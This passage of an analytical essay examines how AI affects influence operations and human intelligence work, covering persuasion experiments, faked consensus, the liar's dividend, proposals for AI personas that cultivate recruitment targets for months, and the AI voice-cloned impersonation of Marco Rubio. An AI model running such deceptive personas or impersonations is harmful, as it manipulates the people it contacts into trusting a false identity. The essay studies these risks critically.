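A chatbot can find out what a person thinks, answer their objections and keep going for as long as they are willing to talk, whereas a newspaper article presents the same argument to every reader.

Experiments suggest that conversational AI can change people's political views, though not mainly by tailoring arguments to each person. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults and measured how far people's views moved. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to about half. Giving it personal information about the participant made a difference of less than one percentage point. The models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also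 tended to make them less accurate.

Hackenburg was also the lead author of an experiment that compared AI with expert human persuaders on about 5,000 Americans. Messages written by GPT-4, a 2023 model, rivalled the experts' messages overall and beat them on some issues. Current models are far more capable, so expert-level persuasion is probably now available to anyone with access to one.

The harder problem for a foreign service is getting people to listen. Participants in these experiments had agreed to read a message or hold a conversation, while an ordinary user can scroll past a stranger's post. The accounts of the two operations that OpenAI exposed do not describe long conversations with individual voters.

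AI could also influence people by making them misjudge what everyone else thinks. *AI swarms could fake public consensus*, from City St George's, describes a policy article in *Science* about large groups of AI agents. Andrea Baronchelli, a co-author of the article, describes the risk as a shift from persuasion to "the manipulation of perceived social norms". His earlier work showed that AI agents can develop shared conventions without central control. Swarms could plausibly extend what the trolls did when they posed as crowds of Americans, but the article warns of a possible risk and doesn't measure the effect of a real campaign.

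### Dismissing real evidence

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that AI made it. Legal scholars call this advantage the "liar's dividend". Making the claim takes almost no resources and doesn't require the politician to use AI. Grey Dynamics raises the related concern that governments might exploit public distrust to discredit genuine evidence.

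In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by falsely dismissing a real scandal as misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned of a real scandal and in some cases then read the politician's denial. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but did little when they had seen it on video. The video result is mildly reassuring, but the researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video was widely available, and people may now be readier to doubt a video.

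This effect could also work against Russia. A party whose emails were leaked, as the Democrats' were in 2016, could now suggest that AI had written the most damaging ones, and some voters might believe it.

### Are editors and chatbots useful fools?

In his 2018 article, Gioe used the term "useful fools" for people, such as Carter Page, whom Russian officers could meet and manipulate. Extending it to the editors and chatbots of 2026 goes beyond his claims there, but is a reasonable way to test how well the concept still applies.

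An editor who publishes an invented journalist's article in good faith seems to qualify, because he serves the operation's purpose without agreeing to work for anyone. NBC News found that the Middle East Monitor, a British site, had published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. But OpenAI thought the Iranian operation looked like a commercial contractor's work and could not identify who was behind it, so it is hard to say that the editors served a foreign intelligence service.

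One of the fake journalists also posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American news site. Anyone can sign up to post there, and staff do not review posts before they appear, so the operators did not have to deceive an editor.

The researchers at the Social Research Center are a closer match to the Tenet commentators. They took a job without knowing who was really offering it, much as the commentators say they did, and never agreed to a secret relationship with a foreign service. Russia also used this method in 2020, when it recruited unwitting freelance journalists, some of them American, to write for a supposedly independent outlet.

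A chatbot that repeats Kremlin propaganda is more like a search engine than an unwitting agent. In the previous decade, search engines also returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects about which there was little else to find. A chatbot has no vanity or ambition for an intelligence officer to exploit, and no allegiance to betray. Thomas Rid did count Twitter among the "unwitting agents" of 2016, but his list included both people and the channels they used.

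Google or Microsoft can correct a chatbot for all its users at once, whereas a warning to one editor may never reach another. Until the chatbot is corrected, anyone who asks the question can get the same false answer.

### Was production ever the bottleneck?

If AI mainly makes content cheaper to produce, a sceptic can argue that it adds little for Russia, which was never short of content. Russian trolls produced plenty in 2016, though the study by Eady and colleagues suggests that they changed few minds on Twitter. The GRU lacked an audience that year until WikiLeaks supplied one. OpenAI's assessment of the two operations of 2026 also supports the sceptic, since the company was most struck that they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

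Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russian "underlings" were using ChatGPT to do less work, and that this helped to get them caught. He thought AI had helped the Iranians more, by giving them prose that read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. A similar Iranian operation would have found that much harder a few years ago. Producing long articles in good English was probably a bigger obstacle for operators like these than for Russia, so AI may do more for newcomers than for the country that Gioe has studied most.

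Another reply to the sceptic is that changing minds is the wrong test of an influence operation. In *Measuring the Impact of State-Sponsored Narrative Laundering*, published in *PNAS* in December 2026, Linvill, Patrick Warren and colleagues examined how far Storm-1516 had changed what people talked about. They followed 11 invented stories alleging corruption by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, over about a year and a half. One claimed that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery in New York. Storm-1516 would invent a story, place it online and use influencers to pass it to communities likely to believe it, until real users were repeating it themselves.

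Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the story appeared, and anyone discussing it had to use the word "Cartier". The researchers could therefore compare the share of X posts about Zelenskyy that contained the word before and after the launch. Linvill and Warren explain in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), that the share started at practically zero. In the week after a launch, the new story made up an average of about 8 per cent of all conversation about Zelenskyy.

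This is better evidence of impact than a count of views, but it has limits. A post that mocks the Cartier story contains the same words as one written by someone who believes it. The researchers also chose stories that were already well documented, so their sample may favour stories that spread. The 8 per cent measures the whole laundering process, including the influencers, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

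Linvill argues that changing what people discuss can be as powerful as changing their minds, because policymakers may mistake the discussion they see for what people believe. The Jade Helm episode is at least consistent with this, since the governor of Texas could have questioned the exercise even if few Texans believed the theory.

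## Deepfakes, false identities and the work of counterintelligence

Counting posts, as Linvill and Warren did, measures how far a story has spread but does not identify the people who helped spread it or whoever first contacted them. When an Iranian operator sends an editor an article under an invented name, the editor can take it down and a fact checker can correct it. But the operator could just as easily use the same false identity to ask a civil servant for an interview. A counterintelligence service therefore also needs to know who else he has contacted, who employs him, and whether any of his contacts gave him something more valuable than publication.

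The FBI could follow the SVR's approach to Carter Page from the Russian side because it had recorded the SVR officer discussing his plans with a colleague. An AI persona has no embassy office to bug and no conversations with colleagues to record, so counterintelligence officers may have to start with the message and the person who received it.

### Gioe on human intelligence in the digital age

Well before AI could hold a convincing conversation, Gioe (2017) imagined in *‘The More Things Change’* how George Smiley, John le Carré's fictional Cold War spymaster, would react to modern espionage methods. Smiley might find some of them unfamiliar, but he would maintain that "personal interaction remains the heart of HUMINT". Gioe believed that no amount of contact through computers can replace the close bond between an officer and an agent. He expected technology to make the work more complex,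 and wanted case officers (who recruit and run agents), their managers and their political masters to understand it better.

Intelligence officers abroad use cover, a false identity or job that explains their presence. The Lobo Institute's *The Relevance of HUMINT in the Digital Era* cites Gioe's chapter on biometrics and the information about officers now available online, both of which make it hard for them to escape detection in hostile countries. If border officials have an officer's fingerprints under one name, he can't safely return under another.

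Gioe returned to the subject in "Smart new world", his 2025 article with Tony Manganello, who spent 11 years as a special agent in the US Secret Service, according to Indiana Wesleyan University's *Faculty Profile*. The subtitle, "adapting human intelligence for the digital age", refers to adapting the work rather than replacing it, which suggests that Gioe's basic view has not changed since 2017. It would also fit the conclusion he reached with Goodman and Stevens in 2020, that intelligence services absorb new technology into work they already do.

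But the claim about the bond between officer and agent now faces a harder test. In 2017, contact through computers meant two people exchanging messages. A machine can now replace one of them, and two recent American publications consider how much of the case officer's job it could do.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, wants intelligence services to give AI part of that job. It published *The Digital Case Officer* in September 2025, after workshops with former officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues that AI will make human sources more valuable, partly because it will make electronic messages less trustworthy. Mulligan, now a researcher at RAND, spent six years at the CIA, until 2014, partly as a case officer in Latin America.

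### From selection to trust

SCSP begins with a story, written by a language model, about a case officer in 2028. Her AI system searches public, commercial and classified data for people who might be open to recruitment. It picks out a researcher in a foreign ministry who seems frustrated at work and has anonymously questioned the ethics of national research policy. With the officer's approval, the system starts a conversation on a technical message board under a false identity. After about a week, the researcher offers a secure way to keep talking. The officer then takes over and arranges a meeting, where she poses as a corporate recruiter.

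In outline, the SVR officer approached Page in much the same way in 2013. AI mainly changes the cost of each step.

Intelligence officers used to select potential recruits largely from the people they happened to meet. AI can search the records of many people and rank them by their access to secrets and their likely motives. Defenders can run the same search first. SCSP expects rival services to check their own security-cleared staff for the weaknesses that western systems would look for. An employer that learned a worker was deep in debt could offer help before a foreign service did, but finding out would require looking closely into employees' private lives.

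AI could let an attacker make first contact with many more people. A human officer can cultivate only a few people at once, and may face arrest or expulsion if one of them reports him. SCSP thinks an AI system could manage hundreds of such conversations, each under an identity with its own history, and could appear on video calls with a generated face. The attacker would lose very little if an approach failed. But every approach leaves a record with someone who may report it, and conversations run by one system may have features in common. If the people approached come forward, defenders could use AI to look for these features.

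Building trust takes longest, but a language model can remember every detail of a conversation and send friendly messages for months. Mulligan expects AI to help human officers too, by advising them on how to talk to a particular person. His own advice on recruiting people who work in AI shows why the argument should suit the person. Some might respond to the argument that America must beat China, while others consider that trivial beside the danger AI poses to humanity and would want to hear that only the United States can develop AI with care.

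It is uncertain how much more persuasive AI can be when it tailors an argument to a person. Tailoring added little in the British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the participants were discussing politics, with nothing at stake. Personal information could matter more in persuading someone to betray their country, which usually takes a long acquaintance and a good understanding of what they want.

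### Meeting in person

Officers and agents build trust best face to face, but meetings are also among the most dangerous parts of an operation. AI probably helps the defender most here. Officers traditionally take a long, roundabout route to a meeting to make sure nobody is following them. SCSP points out that in a city full of cameras, a security service doesn't need to follow them, because the cameras record the whole route. A phone that stops transmitting can itself attract attention. Security services can also keep the records indefinitely, so AI may expose an officer years later by connecting an old trace to a secret meeting. The FBI puts this kind of surveillance in its highest risk category, though the Justice Department's inspector general found the FBI's response "disjointed and inconsistent".

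Mulligan thinks even this surveillance has limits. An officer could hide a memory card in a paper cup and drop the cup in the street for someone else to collect. No security service can investigate every dropped cup in a city, but it can investigate every cup dropped by a known or suspected intelligence officer. Mulligan therefore expects cover to matter more, and expects a growing role for officers with no official connection to their government. A leak of names would also do more damage. Harold Nicholson, a CIA instructor, sold the identities of trainees to Moscow in the 1990s. The agency could manage the harm then, but Mulligan thinks a similar betrayal in the age of AI could be catastrophic.

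### Checking the source

An intelligence service also has to work out whether its own agents are telling the truth. Some invent their reports because they have lost their access or want more money. Few people have the storytelling talent to keep this up, but Mulligan warns that a language model can now supply it. Fabricators also used to struggle to produce convincing photographs or documents without a rival intelligence service's help, an obstacle that generative AI has removed.

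Mulligan wants to use AI to catch fabricators as well. He cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory by analysing facial movements, gaze and head position. He expects it to do worse in the field, but even 98 per cent accuracy would produce many false accusations if few agents were lying. If a service tested 1,000 agents, of whom 20 were lying, and the system was right 98 per cent of the time about liars and honest agents alike, it would catch about 20 liars but also accuse about 20 of the 980 honest agents. Half of its accusations would be wrong. Such a result could justify looking more closely at an agent, but not dismissing one.

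Walk-ins are people who turn up unannounced and offer secrets. Most are of no use, and some are plants from a rival service, but many of the most valuable agents in history began this way. Mulligan suggests letting an AI handle the first conversation, so that officers don't have to show their faces to people who may be dangerous. But a genuine volunteer, already frightened, might leave if no human would meet him.

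### The Rubio impersonation

In mid-June 2025 someone impersonating Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, set up an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". The impostor used it to contact at least five people outside the State Department: three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voicemails in which AI imitated Rubio's voice, and one received a text message inviting them to talk on Signal. The State Department warned its diplomats in a cable dated 3 July, which *The Washington Post* reported the following week. According to the cable, the impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts.

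An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were "not very sophisticated". The news reports did not cover who first became suspicious or what gave the impostor away. The department would not name the people contacted or describe the messages' contents. These gaps make it hard to tell whether the voice was unconvincing or the recipients were just careful.

When the story broke, the authorities did not know who was responsible. The cable linked a separate email campaign that began in April to a Russia-linked hacker, but it made no such link for the Signal messages. The method also reveals little about who was responsible, because anyone can find hours of Rubio's speeches online and use them to clone his voice. The impostor could have been a spy, a criminal or a hoaxer.

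Whoever impersonated Rubio skipped most of the steps in SCSP's story. An impostor can exploit the trust a foreign minister already has in someone else, which a stranger might need months to earn. Voicemail also suited the purpose, because the recipient can't question a recording. The best defence was probably just to ring Rubio's office on a number the minister already had, which could expose the fraud even if the voice sounded right. Gioe, Brinkworth and Miron suggest combining human measures of this kind with technological ones.

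If the impostor had gained access to an account, they could have stolen material for the sort of operation Gioe described in 2018. The GRU got Podesta's emails by phishing, and a familiar voice might fool people who have learned to distrust emails.

### Can a relationship begin with a machine?

Mulligan cites voice-cloning frauds in arguing that people should trust electronic messages less by default. He supports this argument with a simple model in which anything a person says is the sum of a part that depends on what is true and a part that is pure persuasion. The listener hears only the total. As speakers get better at persuasion, the listener should change her mind less in response to what they say, because she can't tell whether truth or skill has moved her. Mulligan concludes that it may become rational to put less trust in anything not said in person.

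He also expects human sources to become more valuable for reasons unrelated to persuasion. AI will make good technical collection cheap, so such collection will give no country much of an advantage, and information that only people can obtain, such as a foreign leader's intentions, will matter more. Human sources can also help sort real material from fake. If a government used AI to produce ten fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value, anyone intercepting them would collect mostly fakes, but an agent who knew which calls had taken place could pick out the real ones.

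These arguments give a service good reason to want more human sources, but not a way to get them. The surveillance that Mulligan describes will make agents harder and more dangerous to meet. His preference for in-person conversation is also hard to reconcile with some of his other proposals. He wants officers to consider using AI to prepare for meetings, and notes that they could already receive its advice through a hidden earpiece. An agent talking to an officer coached by AI would have much the same reason for doubt as someone reading an email.

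SCSP agrees that human sources are indispensable, because technology can show what an adversary does but only people can reliably reveal what it intends. It would use AI for research and early contact, and leave the final decision to recruit to an accountable human. SCSP is less consistent about trust. It says an algorithm can't build the trust needed to convince someone to betray their country, yet it also describes an AI chatting with a target for months "until trust is established", and its summary lists building trust among the things AI can now do.

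Mulligan and SCSP both want AI to help vet agents and coach officers, but they disagree over whether it should make the first approach and develop the relationship. If Mulligan is right about electronic messages, many sensible targets will ignore SCSP's personas, and some of those who reply may be working for the other side. Gioe's 2017 chapter also counts against relying on personas, because it treats the bond between two people as central to the work. SCSP acknowledges that an agent might feel betrayed and stop cooperating if he discovered that he had risked his life because of conversations with a machine.

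To settle the matter, a service would need to compare approaches begun by AI with similar ones begun by officers, looking at how many produced an agent, how much of the agent's reporting other sources confirmed, and how often a rival service found out. Any service with such records will keep them secret, so outsiders have to rely on court cases and evidence from crime. SCSP cites a survey in which more than one person in three knew someone whom an AI chatbot had approached in an online scam. This shows that criminals are trying the method, but not how often it works. Recruiting an agent also differs from a romance scam because the agent knowingly risks prison.

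AI may prove better at finding useful fools than at recruiting agents. People asked to become agents have good reason to want to know who is asking, while useful fools don't have to be told anything. The researchers whom the Russians hired for their Latin American think tank needed only a job and a plausible employer, and AI can help invent the employer.
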